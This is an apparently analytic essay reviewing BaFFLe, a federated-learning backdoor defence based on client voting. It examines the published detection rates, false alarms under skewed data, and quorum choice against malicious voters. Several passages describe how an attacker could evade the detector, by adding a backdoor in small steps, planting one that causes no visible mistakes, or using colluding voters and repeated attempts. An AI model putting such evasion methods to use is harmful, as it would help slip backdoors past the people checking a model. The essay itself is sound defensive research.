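Anyone implementing the test has to settle a few details, starting with an index in Algorithm 2. The history of $\ell + 1$ models gives $\ell$ past changes, so the new model's change is number $\ell + 1$. But the algorithm as printed compares the score of change number $\ell$ with the threshold and never scores the new one. A client that followed it literally would judge the last model the server accepted. This is almost certainly a slip, because the text describes a test of the new model, and a test that ran one round late could not have produced the detection rates in the paper.

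Andreina and colleagues define the errors as fractions but describe the vector as a list of whole numbers, so it is also unclear whether the vector contains fractions or counts. The difference matters a lot for non-IID data, though it would matter little if every client had the same number of examples in each class, because LOF depends on ratios of distances. For a client with four horses and 100 cats, one more mistake on a horse changes the error rate by 25 percentage points, and one more mistake on a cat changes it by one point. With fractions, the rarest classes therefore dominate the distances, while with counts every mistake has the same weight. The source-focused error, if it is a fraction, is also undefined for any class the client doesn't have.

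Möllering's thesis has a similar ambiguity. Her definition divides the number of examples wrongly assigned to a class by the number of examples outside that class, but her pseudocode divides it by the total number of mistakes, so the result stays the same if a new model makes twice as many of these mistakes for every class.

The third question is whether clients keep their validation data out of training. The protocol uses the same symbol for a client's training and validation data, but the description of the experiments mentions dividing the test data among the clients and the server, which suggests that the two are separate. In Möllering's experiments with IID data, each client had 500 training images and 100 separate test images.

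A client gets a cleaner test from images it did not train on, because the model may have partly memorised the client's training images. The model's error rate on those images would then be unusually low and could change just because the client had recently contributed. However, keeping the data separate makes the validation sets small. With 100 test images in ten classes, a single mistake changes a class's error rate by about ten percentage points. On FEMNIST, dividing all 82,587 test images among 3,550 clients would leave each with about 23.

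Very small validation sets also cause a problem for LOF. Once a model has stabilised, a client with 23 images may often see no change, so many of its past changes will be identical. Breunig and colleagues note that a point's density becomes infinite if it has at least $k$ exact duplicates. With $k = 10$, this happens when 11 of the 20 past changes are the same. Any different change then gets an infinite score, even if it is only one extra mistake. Breunig and colleagues assume there are no duplicates, so an implementation of BaFFLe needs a rule to handle them, such as their suggestion of counting only neighbours at distinct positions.

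### A test of changes, not of models

The client looks only at differences between successive models, so it can miss a backdoor that both models share. A "clean" vote means only that the latest change looked normal on this client's examples. Even a hundred such votes in a row would not establish that the model is free of backdoors.

An attacker could also take smaller steps. In the small example, a change of (6,0) scores 5.05, but a change of (1,0) scores 1 and passes. An attack that adds one mistake at a time could therefore get further than one that adds all six at once, if the backdoor survives the honest training in between. A backdoor that causes no new mistakes on the client's examples doesn't show up in the vector, even if it is added all at once. It might still be visible in the network's internal activations, though Möllering tried a test of that kind and dropped it.

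A vote of "poisoned" means only that the model changed in an unusual way on the client's own data. An honest contributor with an unusual collection of pictures can also cause such a change by shifting the error rate of one class, and the client cannot tell this apart from an attack.

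## Detection rates in the BaFFLe experiments

A single client's "poisoned" vote is weak evidence, so the defence depends on how often the combined votes give the right decision. Andreina and colleagues measured this on two image datasets and report that BaFFLe can detect 100% of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 5%.

### The set-up

Both experiments train ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, with 100 clients for CIFAR-10 and 3,550 for FEMNIST. The data is split unevenly among clients using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.9. In each round, ten clients contribute updates and ten validate the global model. A single malicious client attacks using model replacement.

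The attacker plants the striped-wall backdoor on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, the attacker changes the label of a whole class to another label chosen at random. The attacker has more examples of this class than of any other, which favours the attack.

Andreina and colleagues compare voting by the clients, a test by the server alone, and a combination in which the server adds an eleventh vote and five "poisoned" votes are still enough for a rejection. They also vary the server's share of the data, which is 10%, 5% or 1% on CIFAR-10. If these are shares of the 10,000 test images, the server has 1,000, 500 or 100 images and the average client has between 90 and 99. At the smallest share, the server would then have about as much data as an average client.

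### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows the lowest and highest rates across the three data splits, with a quorum of $q = 5$ and a model that had already stabilised.

| Look-back ℓ | False alarms, clients | False alarms, server | False alarms, both | Misses, clients | Misses, server | Misses, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 16.4–19.3% | 2.1–3.6% | 0–10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 11.4–19.3% | 2.9–4.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
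| 30 | 0–2.1% | 2.1–16.8% | 0–3.2% | 20–60% | 0–40% | 0–20% |

The abstract's figures match the row for $\ell = 20$. In that row, the server alone also caught every attack, even with only 100 images, about as many as a client has. The perfect detection rate is therefore little evidence for voting. The benefit of voting at this setting is fewer false alarms, since the clients rejected 2.1% to 2.9% of clean models and the server rejected 11.4% to 19.3%.

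A low false-alarm rate matters a great deal when attacks are rare. Suppose one round in 100 is poisoned and the defence catches every attack. With a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, about one rejection in four would be a real attack, compared with about one in 15 at the server's rate of 13.6% on the same data split.

Adding the server's vote to the clients' did not change the miss rate at $\ell = 20$ and slightly increased false alarms on two of the three splits. It helped much more at $\ell = 30$. When the server held 10% of the data, the clients alone missed 60% of attacks, the combination missed 10%, and the server alone missed none. If both configurations used the same client votes, then in most of the attacks the clients missed, four clients had voted "poisoned" and the server added the fifth vote needed for detection.

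### Results on FEMNIST

At $\ell = 10$, all three configurations missed every attack on FEMNIST. At $\ell = 20$, all three detected every attack, and client voting also had no false alarms. At $\ell = 30$, client voting missed 10% of attacks on one data split and none on the other two.

At $\ell = 10$ the defence rejected no models, clean or poisoned, in any configuration or on any split. Andreina and colleagues conclude that a look-back of 10 is too short. That may be right, but the result is odd because flipping a whole class should cause a large jump in that class's error rate, and the server had hundreds of images on two of the splits. The test may have a fault in its implementation or threshold, so I would not treat this row as a measurement of how hard the attack is to detect.

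At $\ell = 20$, the server's false-alarm rate rises from zero to 2.9% and then 17.9% as its share of the data falls from 1% to 0.5% and then 0.1%, or from about 830 test images to about 80. (The text gives the smallest share as 0.01%, but the clients hold 99.9%, which leaves 0.1% for the server.) The pattern is less clear on CIFAR-10, where the server's false-alarm rate was highest with 500 images rather than 100.

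The perfect score at $\ell = 20$ comes from an easy case. If the flipped class makes up a tenth of the images, overall accuracy falls by up to ten percentage points, and a simple accuracy check would probably detect the attack. The striped-wall backdoor on CIFAR-10 is a much better test, because nearly all cars should still get the right label.

The attack may also have disturbed more than the flipped class. Andreina and colleagues say that all clients detected it, yet the average client has only about 23 test images. Even with just ten classes, a Dirichlet division with a parameter of 0.9 would leave about a third of the clients with no test images of the flipped class. Those clients could not have detected the flip, so they must have detected other new mistakes.

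The lack of false alarms may be partly because the model changed so little in clean rounds. If the global learning rate was 1, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments, ten contributors among 3,550 clients would move the global model 1/355 of the way towards their average, compared with a tenth of the way on CIFAR-10. Most clients had few test images, so they would then see no change between clean models.

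### Choosing the quorum

Andreina and colleagues also varied the quorum threshold $q$ from 3 to 9. On CIFAR-10, the miss rate fell sharply towards zero once $q$ was 7 or lower. Nearly every attack must therefore have received at least seven "poisoned" votes from the ten clients, two more than the default threshold of 5 requires. Lowering $q$ below 7 slightly increased false alarms.

BaFFLe recommends a quorum threshold $q$ from 5 to 7, where misses and false alarms were both close to zero on all three splits. Adding the server's vote caused a few more false alarms at $q \leq 5$ but helped above 6, where client votes alone were more likely to fall short of the quorum.

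On FEMNIST, every quorum from 3 to 9 gave no misses and no false alarms, so at least nine clients must have voted against each poisoned model and at most two against each clean one. This again suggests that the attack was very easy to detect, and it means that the FEMNIST results don't help in choosing a quorum.

### Attacks on a model that is still learning

The results above come from the stabilised model. In the experiment that started from scratch, the backdoors from rounds 100 and 300 faded before the defence began, and the defence later missed one attack, on FEMNIST.

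That result is hard to judge because the paper does not state the number of attacks consistently. The description of the method gives ten injections, one every 15 rounds from round 530. The discussion of the results gives 12 between rounds 530 and 680, and the caption of the figure describes a schedule from round 550 that has room for only nine. It's also unclear whether the one miss occurred in a single plotted run or across all five repetitions. One miss in a single run would be a miss rate of 8% to 11%, while one in five runs would be about 2%.

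Even the less favourable interpretation of the results is encouraging, because a changing model is harder to monitor than a stable one. But the CIFAR-10 attacks, again the more informative half, all plant the same backdoor.

### How many attacks the rates are based on

Andreina and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and describe three injections per run, which would make 15 attacks per setting. But the published detection rates fit ten attacks better.

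The reported miss rates are evidence that each run has two attacks. At $\ell = 10$, client voting has a miss rate of 10% on two of the CIFAR-10 splits, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across runs. A single miss in five runs gives exactly these numbers if each run has two attacks, but would give 6.7% and 13 points if each had three. The other non-zero miss rates in the table also fit two attacks per run.

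The false-alarm rates also suggest that each run had only two poisoned rounds while the defence was active. At $\ell = 10$ and $\ell = 20$, every rate matches a multiple of 1/140 after rounding, which suggests 28 clean rounds in each of five runs. The defence was active for 30 rounds per run, from round 21 to round 50, so the other two would be poisoned. This is an inference from rounded figures, and the paper does not explain the missing third injection.

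On this reading, "no misses" at $\ell = 20$ means no misses in ten attacks. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of ten detections in a row is $(1-m)^{10}$, which stays above 5% until

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

At the 95% confidence level, the defence could therefore still miss up to about 26% of such attacks. If there were in fact 15 attacks, the bound would be about 18%. Combining the three data splits would give 30 attacks and lower the bound to about 10%, but only if the splits came from independent training runs, which the paper does not show.

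The calculation also treats the attacks as independent, although they all insert the same backdoor into a model that starts from the same stable state. More runs of this kind would give a better estimate of the detection rate for the backdoor based on cars in front of striped walls, but wouldn't show how well the defence detects other backdoors.

In the main results, client voting misses no ordinary attacks at the split where the clients hold 99% of the data. But when Andreina and colleagues list the miss rates for ordinary attacks again, for comparison with adaptive ones, the rate at that split is 11.1%. One version of the paper mentions a quorum of 6 for this comparison, which could explain the difference, since a higher quorum makes misses more likely.

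The false-alarm rates are more reliable because there were many more clean rounds. At $\ell = 20$, client voting rejected three or four clean models out of 140, while the server rejected between 16 and 27. A gap that large on all three splits is unlikely to be due to chance. Four rejections in 140 are compatible with a true rate between roughly 1% and 7%, so "below 5%" is plausible but not certain.

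### Tuning on the attacks being reported

The small samples matter more here because Andreina and colleagues also used them to choose the settings. They selected $\ell = 20$ because it came closest to balancing misses and false alarms in the same experiments that produced the 100% detection rate. A fairer test would choose $\ell$ and $q$ using one set of attacks and report the rates on another.

The neighbouring settings suggest that this choice matters. At $\ell = 30$, client voting missed six, four and two of the ten inferred attacks on the three CIFAR-10 splits. At $\ell = 10$, it missed at most one on CIFAR-10 but all of them on FEMNIST. Someone deploying the defence on a new dataset would have to choose a look-back without knowing which attacks to expect. False alarms during clean training would be a poor guide, because the setting that missed every attack on FEMNIST raised none.

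Möllering's earlier experiments are a useful comparison because they include far more attacks. She poisoned every tenth round, and her best client vote detected 80% of the poisoned rounds, apparently 2,867 out of 3,600 (again inferred from the published decimals). Her results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points for that vote.

BaFFLe probably has the better test, but the conditions also differed. Möllering used a smaller network with an accuracy of about 78% and started the defence almost immediately. It is hard to say how much of the improvement from 80% to 100% comes from the new test without running both tests under the same conditions.

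Möllering also used three backdoors: cars in front of striped walls, green cars and cars with racing stripes. When the server ran one of her tests alone, she gave racing stripes as an example of a successful defence and green cars as an example of a failure. Andreina and colleagues used only the striped-wall backdoor, so their CIFAR-10 rates don't show whether BaFFLe would do better on the other two.

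### Independent tests

Rieger and colleagues ran BaFFLe as a baseline in 2022. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) proposes a rival defence, in which the server compares the individual clients' models, and tests both methods on three image datasets and two text datasets. BaFFLe's quorum was 5 and its look-back was 10 or 20. The trigger was a square pattern of pixels in the image attacks and the word "Hoo" in the text attacks.

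The researchers describe BaFFLe's performance as "unstable" across the datasets. It did better on text than on images, which they attribute to the text backdoor causing more visible mistakes on ordinary data. They report that their own method improved the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, by an average of 15% with IID data and 20% with non-IID data.

These results are a reason for caution, though the test puts BaFFLe at a disadvantage. There were only ten clients, the attacks came early, in round 10, 20 or 30, and the image backdoors were pixel patterns, whereas BaFFLe is meant for more settled models and semantic backdoors. Each comparison also covers only 15 combinations of attack round and share of malicious clients, three of them without an attacker, so its scores may be based on as few decisions as the original ones. The rival method needs clean test data at the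 server and access to individual updates, so it can't be used with secure aggregation.

No replication of the original set-up from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. Repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment with $\ell$ and $q$ fixed in advance, a few hundred attacks and all three car backdoors would be enough to settle most of the questions about the published miss rate.

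## False alarms when clients hold different data

In BaFFLe's CIFAR-10 experiments, ten voting clients rejected 2% to 3% of clean models at the recommended look-back. An honest client can vote against a clean model because it has too few images to tell a real change from chance, because it has no images of some class, or because the model's behavior on its data really has changed. A quorum handles chance errors well, but it helps much less with real changes, since many voters may notice the same change.

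### Too few images per class

A CIFAR-10 client with 500 images has about 50 per class, so one changed prediction moves a class's error rate by two percentage points. BaFFLe's CIFAR-10 clients probably had only ten validation images per class, in which case one changed prediction moves the rate by ten points.

Only predictions that switch between right and wrong change the error rate. Suppose that in a clean round, 2% of a class's images become new mistakes and another 2% switch from wrong to right, all by chance. For a client with $m$ images of the class, the change in the error rate then averages zero, with a standard deviation of

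$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02+0.02}{m}} = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

| Images of the class | Effect of one changed prediction | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 points | 8.9 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 6.3 points |
| 50 | 2 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |

If a backdoor raises the error rate on ordinary cars by six percentage points, the change is more than nine standard deviations for a client with 1,000 cars, about two for a client with 50, and less than one for a client with ten.

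This kind of noise can cause false alarms when changes are rare. A client whose error rates often jump will tolerate another jump. But suppose the model is so stable that only 0.2% of images switch in each direction per round. A client with five horses would then see no change for horses in about two out of three 20-round histories. When a prediction finally changes, the error rate for horses moves by 20 points, which is unlike anything in the client's history.

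### Classes that a client does not have

A client whose data contains no cars cannot detect new mistakes on cars. It can still detect some of the damage from a backdoor that makes the model label cars as birds, for example if the model also starts to label the client's trucks as birds. Missing classes therefore mainly cause missed backdoors rather than false alarms, because the client votes "clean" when it lacks evidence.

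Classes missing from a client's data can also cause false alarms, depending on how an implementation calculates the target-focused error. If it is the share of images the model labels "bird" that show something else, a client without birds gets an error of 100% as soon as the model labels a single image "bird". If the model labels none "bird", the error is undefined, and an implementation would probably set it to zero. One mistake could then move the error from 0 to 100%. Counting mistakes, or dividing them by the size of the whole dataset, avoids the problem.

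Clients fairly often lack test images of some class, even when the data is only moderately skewed. If Andreina and colleagues divided the test images class by class with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, about one CIFAR-10 client in ten would have no test images of a given class, and about two in three would lack at least one of the ten classes.

### Honest updates that change the model

The model also depends on which clients contribute to each round. With the same Dirichlet parameter, ten contributors together hold about 500 training images of cats, give or take 160. After a round with few cat images, the new model may be slightly worse at recognising cats. A client that reports this as a backdoor has correctly detected the drop but mistaken its cause.

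A single unusual contributor can have a similar effect. Suppose its photos teach the model to recognise a kind of ship it used to get wrong, but the new model also starts to label a few aeroplanes as ships. Voters with aeroplanes then see new mistakes, while voters with many of the unfamiliar ships see a sudden improvement, which also counts as unusual under the local outlier factor.

Larger validation sets would not prevent these alarms, because they would only make the change easier to see.

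### How a quorum suppresses chance errors

If each of ten honest voters raises a false alarm with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least five false alarms is

$$P(\text{rejection}) = \sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}.$$

Andreina and colleagues don't report how often individual clients voted against clean models. The server's false-alarm rates, which ranged from 11.4% to 19.3% at a look-back of 20, can serve as a rough substitute.

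| False-alarm rate of each voter | Clean models rejected by five or more of ten |
|---|---|
| 11.4% | 0.3% |
| 19.3% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 62% |

The quorum is very effective when individual voters are fairly reliable, but the benefit disappears quickly as they become less reliable. False-alarm rates of 30% or more are plausible for a test that uses an average as its threshold, as BaFFLe's does. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* describes another such detector, which flags every client whose anomaly score is above the round's average. In runs without an attacker, it flagged between 30% and 60% of honest clients. BaFFLe instead compares each score with the client's own recent average, so its rate could well be lower.

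### Voters who make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that clients make mistakes independently of one another. That is reasonable for chance errors, since each client tests the model on different images. But all ten clients test the same model, so if it really has become worse at recognising cats, every client with enough cat images may vote against it.

Suppose a real shift happens in 5% of clean rounds, and each client then votes "poisoned" with 80% probability. In the other rounds, the probability is 7.8%. Each client's overall false-alarm rate is still 11.4%, but the vote now rejects about 5% of clean models instead of 0.3%. Nearly all of these rejections happen in rounds with a real shift.

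The published figures are weak evidence of such an effect. On the CIFAR-10 split where the server probably had about as much data as an average client, the server's false-alarm rate was 13.6%. Ten independent voters with that rate would reject about one clean model over the 140 rounds that were apparently clean, but the clients rejected four.

The difference could come from correlated votes, from clients with skewed data making more mistakes than the server, or from chance. The server's 19 false alarms in 140 rounds are compatible with a true rate of about 20%, and at that rate independent voters would reject 3.3% of clean models. The individual votes would settle the question by showing whether false alarms cluster in particular rounds.

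Andreina and colleagues acknowledge that honest clients can misjudge a model when their data differ. They estimate how many do so from the votes on poisoned models, where up to five of the ten clients are wrong. This measures how often clients miss an attack, but not how often they reject a clean model. A client that always votes "clean", for instance, misses every attack but never raises a false alarm.

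### Who bears the cost

Every client loses the same small share of its contributions if false alarms are random, but the losses can be very uneven if the alarms depend on who contributed.

Suppose one client in 100 has data so unusual that the vote rejects half of the rounds that client contributes to, compared with 3% of all other rounds. That client loses half of its contributions, while each of the others loses about 7%. The overall false-alarm rate is just under 8%, so an operator who sees only this number would not know that the model learns much less from one client than from the rest.

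A client whose honest updates trigger false alarms may be the only one with many examples of a rare class or an uncommon variant. Repeated rejections would then keep the model inaccurate on those inputs. As a result, the client's next honest update will again change the model more than usual, which can trigger another false alarm.

Voting gives such clients some protection. Few voters will notice a change that affects only a rare class, so their votes to reject it probably won't reach the quorum. The risk of a false alarm is greatest when learning the rare class also changes predictions for common ones, as when the model starts to label aeroplanes as ships.

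The best evidence that false alarms concentrate on a few clients comes from FedMAST, a detector that doesn't use voting. Instead, the server examines each client's update for unusual structure and unusual changes over time. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten selected per round, mostly with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. Across six attack experiments, five data partitions (each one client's data) accounted for 6.5% of the honest updates but 33.2% of the wrongly rejected ones. FedMAST rejected 69.2% of the honest updates from these five partitions and 13.5% overall, which implies about 10% for the remaining partitions.

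Picking the worst five partitions after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but chance alone cannot explain it. If every partition had the same true rate of 13.5% and appeared only 20 times, the worst five would have a rate of around 30%.

A lopsided class mix did not fully explain which clients were affected. In a run with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, the five most affected clients had 83% of their honest updates rejected, yet their most common class made up 43.3% of their data, slightly less than the 45.9% for clients in general. A server predicting false alarms from class counts would probably have missed them. *Coward* (2025) points to another possible factor, reporting that some honest clients have both a large amount of data and a strong skew, and that detectors' misjudgements are associated with the size of the updates.

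Main-task accuracy in that run fell only from 95.74% before the attack to 95.26% at the end. This small drop is reassuring about the model as a whole, but accuracy is averaged over all test images, so it would barely change if the model became worse for five clients in 100.

FedMAST's figures may overstate the problem for BaFFLe. FedMAST checks each update separately, whereas BaFFLe's voters see an unusual update only after the server has averaged it with nine others. However, FedMAST can drop one client's update and keep the other nine.

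The accuracy lost to the rejections also depends on the task. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences that filter individual updates, using 20 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. FLAME wrongly flagged about 32% of honest clients on every dataset. Its accuracy was only 0.3 points lower than that of plain averaging on handwritten digits (MNIST), but 6.8 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 13 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Some of this loss comes from the noise that FLAME adds to the model. A variant of Snowball, another defence, flagged nearly 88% of honest clients, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90% to 55%.

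### How mild a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9 is

Andreina and colleagues tested only one degree of skew, and most of their clients would have at least a few images of nearly every class. Researchers also use much more skewed splits, in which each client has images of only one or two classes. The table compares the splits for 100 clients and ten classes, assuming about 100 test images and 500 training images per client.

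| Division of the data | Clients with no test images of a given class | Average number of ten voters with that class | Rounds in which no contributor has that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, 0.9 | 11% | 8.9 | almost none |
| Dirichlet, 0.3 | 35% | 6.5 | almost none |
| Two classes per client | 80% | 2 | 10% |
| One class per client | 90% | 1 | 33% |

With one class per client, about a third of the classes are missing from the training data in an average round. The model's per-class error rates would probably swing much more than in BaFFLe's experiments. The clients' checks would tolerate some of this, because the clients' histories would also contain large swings.

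More uneven splits also make it harder for voters to agree. If the model gets worse only at recognising cars, only clients with cars can detect it. With one class per client, five or more of the ten voters would have cars in only about one round in 1,500. The vote would then rarely reject a model because of an honest shift in one class, but it would also rarely catch a backdoor whose only side effect is new mistakes on cars. The false-alarm rate could therefore be very low simply because the vote can hardly reject anything.

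The independent comparison in *Runtime Backdoor Detection* also tests no skew stronger than a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. Under repeated attacks, BaFFLe reduced backdoor accuracy by an average of 25.9 points with evenly divided data and 25.1 points with skewed data. The mild skew therefore had little effect on how well BaFFLe suppressed backdoors, but these figures don't measure how many clean models it rejected.

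The most relevant results for client voting under much stronger skew come from Rieger and colleagues, whose clients vote on individual local models. They varied how much of each client's data came from one or two main classes, from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, and report no false positives at any setting. They also tested ten clients that each had a different class, four of them malicious, and report perfect detection. In a run with 20 honest clients, 40% of which shared the same main class, the vote excluded none of them.

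These results show that client voting can work under strong skew, but they don't carry over to BaFFLe. Each client had 2,560 images, about five times as many as in the 500-image example. The clients also examined the outputs of every layer, which contain much more information than a count of mistakes, and compared models from the same round. If each of the 22 one-class and two-class settings on CIFAR-10 covers one round with 11 honest models, the perfect record is based on 242 honest models, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2%.

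### Possible remedies

One option is to make sure that enough voters have each class. The server could choose validating clients by the classes they hold, but it would first have to learn each client's class mix, which is private. If it chose voters at random instead, and each client held one class, it would need about 50 to get an average of five with cars. Matching voters to classes is easier when clients test individual updates than when they test a global model that combines ten of them, because any class may have changed in the global model.

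*BoBa* (2024) takes a related approach, grouping clients by their estimated data distribution and then looking for malicious updates within each group. *BoBa* argues that detectors do poorly on skewed data largely because they don't know how the clients' data are distributed. The method analyses individual updates, so it doesn't work with the secure aggregation that BaFFLe uses.

Clients with too little data could also abstain. This works well if the server lowers the quorum accordingly and the abstaining clients are the unreliable ones. Suppose five of ten independent voters have a false-alarm rate of 11.4% and the other five have a rate of 40%. With a quorum of five, the server rejects 7.3% of clean models. If the five unreliable voters abstain and the server requires three of the remaining five votes to reject a model, the share falls to 1.2%.

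But if all ten clients have a rate of 19.3%, the same change raises false alarms from 2.8% to 5.3%, because chance errors are less likely to cancel out in a smaller group. Clients would therefore need a good rule for when to abstain, and FedMAST's results suggest that the class mix alone may not be enough to decide this. If the server keeps the quorum at five, an abstention counts as a "clean" vote, as a dropped connection does.

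BaFFLe already gives each client its own threshold, so its measured false-alarm rates reflect this remedy, at least for mild skew. Subramanian and colleagues suggest client-specific calibration for FedMAST too, but they have not tested it.

BaFFLe's clients could also require stronger evidence before voting "poisoned". If a client votes "poisoned" only when the new score exceeds all of its last 20 scores, a clean model has a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of triggering a false alarm, as long as clean scores don't drift over time. With only five past scores, the chance is 1 in 6. Both rules have a known false-alarm rate, unlike a rule based on the average of five scores. However, clients would miss more poisoned models, and the increase could be as large as when Möllering widened the tolerance of her test.

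A BaFFLe client could avoid false alarms from a single changed prediction by ignoring any change that involves fewer than, say, three images. The detector in *Runtime Backdoor Detection* has a comparable safeguard. It stops searching when the remaining clients are close enough to one another, because it might otherwise flag nearly half of them when there is no attacker. A minimum number of images would be easy to test, but a client with only four horse images would then almost never flag new mistakes on horses.

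Finally, the server could ask more clients to vote. With 20 independent voters and a quorum of ten, the share of rejected clean models falls from 2.8% to 0.2% if each voter has a false-alarm rate of 19.3%, and from 15% to about 5% if the rate is 30%. The server would have to send the history to twice as many clients. Andreina and colleagues always used ten validating clients, so they did not measure this effect. Extra voters would also not prevent rejections caused by real shifts in the model. In the earlier example, where such shifts occur in 5% of clean rounds, 20 voters would still reject about 5% of clean models.

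## Malicious voters and the choice of quorum

Honest voters sometimes misjudge a model because they have little data or unusual data. A malicious voter can choose when to vote incorrectly. It can call a clean model "poisoned", which discards a round of honest training, or call a poisoned model "clean", which helps a backdoor enter the global model. The quorum threshold $q$ has to limit both attacks, but raising it to make clean models harder to block also makes it easier for malicious voters to get a poisoned model accepted.

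Malicious voters also have the trigger, which honest voters lack. This lets them run their own backdoor images through the new model before they vote and see whether the attack worked.

### If honest voters were always right

Suppose that $n_M$ of the $n$ voters are malicious and that honest voters never make mistakes. A clean model then gets at most $n_M$ "poisoned" votes, all of them lies, so $q$ must be larger than $n_M$. A poisoned model gets at least $n - n_M$ such votes, one from each honest voter, so $q$ must not be larger than that. Andreina and colleagues combine the two requirements:

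$$n_M < q \le n - n_M.$$

With ten voters, three of them malicious, any quorum from 4 to 7 works. With four malicious voters, only 5 and 6 work, and with five, nothing does. A suitable quorum exists only if fewer than half of the voters are malicious, which is BaFFLe's honest-majority assumption. (One step of the published derivation has $n_M \le n - q + 1$, which would allow a quorum one vote higher than the honest voters can reach. The final condition is correct.)

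### Adding honest mistakes

Now suppose that each honest voter detects a poisoned model with probability $d$ and raises a false alarm on a clean one with probability $a$. On average, a clean model gets up to $n_M + a(n-n_M)$ "poisoned" votes, and a poisoned model gets at least $d(n-n_M)$. A workable quorum has to lie between the two:

$$n_M + a(n-n_M) < q \le d(n-n_M).$$

There is room for one only if $n_M < (d-a)(n-n_M)$. Solving for $n_M$ gives

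$$n_M < \frac{(d-a)\,n}{1+d-a}.$$

Andreina and colleagues give limits of 3.33 and 3.75 malicious voters out of ten, which follow from the formula with $d = 0.5$ and $d = 0.6$ if honest voters never raise false alarms. The value of 0.5 comes from their tests against an attacker who knows the defence, in which at least five of the ten clients detected most of the poisoned models.

The limits are optimistic for two reasons. First, honest voters sometimes raise false alarms, and a false-alarm rate of only 10% lowers the first limit from 3.33 to 2.86. Second, the quorum has to be a whole number. With $d = 0.5$ and three malicious voters, it would have to be more than 3 but at most 3.5, so no quorum works.

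| Detection rate $d$ | False-alarm rate $a$ | Limit from the formula | Most malicious voters with a workable quorum | Workable quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.33 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.86 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3.75 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.75 | 3 | 5 |

The first three rows all need a quorum below 5, whereas BaFFLe recommends 5 to 7. At $q = 5$ and $d = 0.5$, ten honest voters only just reach the quorum on average, so replacing one with a malicious voter would bring the average below it. To tolerate three malicious voters at $q = 5$, the other seven would need a detection rate of at least 5/7, or about 71%.

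The paper uses the symbol ρ in two opposite senses. In the results, ρ is the share of honest voters who are wrong about a poisoned model, so $d = 1-\rho$. In the formula for the quorum, $q = \rho(n - n_M)$, it has to be the share who are right. That formula also assumes that honest voters are wrong about clean models as often as about poisoned ones. If half of them were wrong in both cases, the defence could tolerate zero malicious voters, not three.

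### From averages to chances

These conditions compare average numbers of votes, but the count in a single round can differ a lot from the average. The table shows results for $q = 5$ and ten voters, assuming honest voters make independent mistakes, with a false-alarm rate of 20% and a detection rate of 80%. The false-alarm rate is close to what Andreina and colleagues measured when the server ran the test alone. The detection rate is a guess. It is probably a little low for their ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, since nearly all of those got at least seven votes out of ten.

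| Malicious voters | Clean models rejected if they always vote "poisoned" | Poisoned models accepted if they always vote "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 42% | 15% |
| 4 | 74% | 34% |

Satisfying the condition on averages only means that the vote is right more often than not. With three malicious voters, $q = 5$ satisfies it, since the expected number of "poisoned" votes is 4.4 for a clean model and 5.6 for a poisoned one. But the vote still rejects 42% of clean models if the three vote "poisoned", and accepts 15% of poisoned models if they vote "clean".

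The results also depend heavily on how well honest voters detect the attack. If they detect it only 60% of the time, the vote accepts 17% of poisoned models with no malicious voters and 58% with three.

Andreina and colleagues report no experiment with dishonest voters. They apparently based their recommended range of 5 to 7 only on votes from clients that ran the test honestly.

### Who ends up on the panel

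The server draws its voters at random, so the number of malicious ones changes from round to round. If 20% of all clients are malicious, a panel of ten has two malicious voters on average, but it has four or more about 12% of the time. (This is for a large population. With exactly 100 clients, it is 11%.)

With the same false-alarm and detection rates as before, malicious clients who make up 20% of the population could get an average of 27% of clean models rejected or 11% of poisoned ones accepted across all possible panels. If they make up 10%, the figures are 12% and 3.4%.

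Even a 3.4% chance of success matters, because a rejected attacker stays in the pool and can keep trying. If successive votes are independent, an attacker with 10% of the clients has an even chance of getting a backdoor accepted within about 20 attempts. This would take about 31 rounds, since at least one malicious client contributes in 65% of rounds. An attacker with 20% of the clients would need six attempts for the same chance. If all the voters were honest, it would take more than 100 attempts.

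An attacker that knew the voters before submitting an update could wait for a favourable panel and attack only then. BaFFLe's server prevents this by drawing the voters after it has computed the new model, as long as the attacker cannot predict the draw.

A larger panel is less likely to have a malicious majority. Rieger and colleagues calculate the probability for voters drawn from 1,000 clients and find it negligible when a small share of clients is malicious, even with fewer than 50 voters. By the same calculation, a panel of 50 would have a malicious majority less than once in a million draws if 20% of clients are malicious, but about 5% of the time if 40% are.

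If 20% of clients are malicious, increasing the number of voters in BaFFLe from 10 to 50 and raising the quorum to 25 would cut the rejection of clean models from 27% to about 3% and the acceptance of poisoned models from 11% to under 2%. The server would have to send out about 10 GB of uncompressed models per round instead of 2 GB. The improvement depends on voters making mistakes independently, and more voters wouldn't help against an attack that most honest clients cannot detect.

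### Which lie matters more

A false "clean" vote can do more damage than a false "poisoned" vote, since it can let in a backdoor that is hard to remove later rather than just waste a round or two of training.

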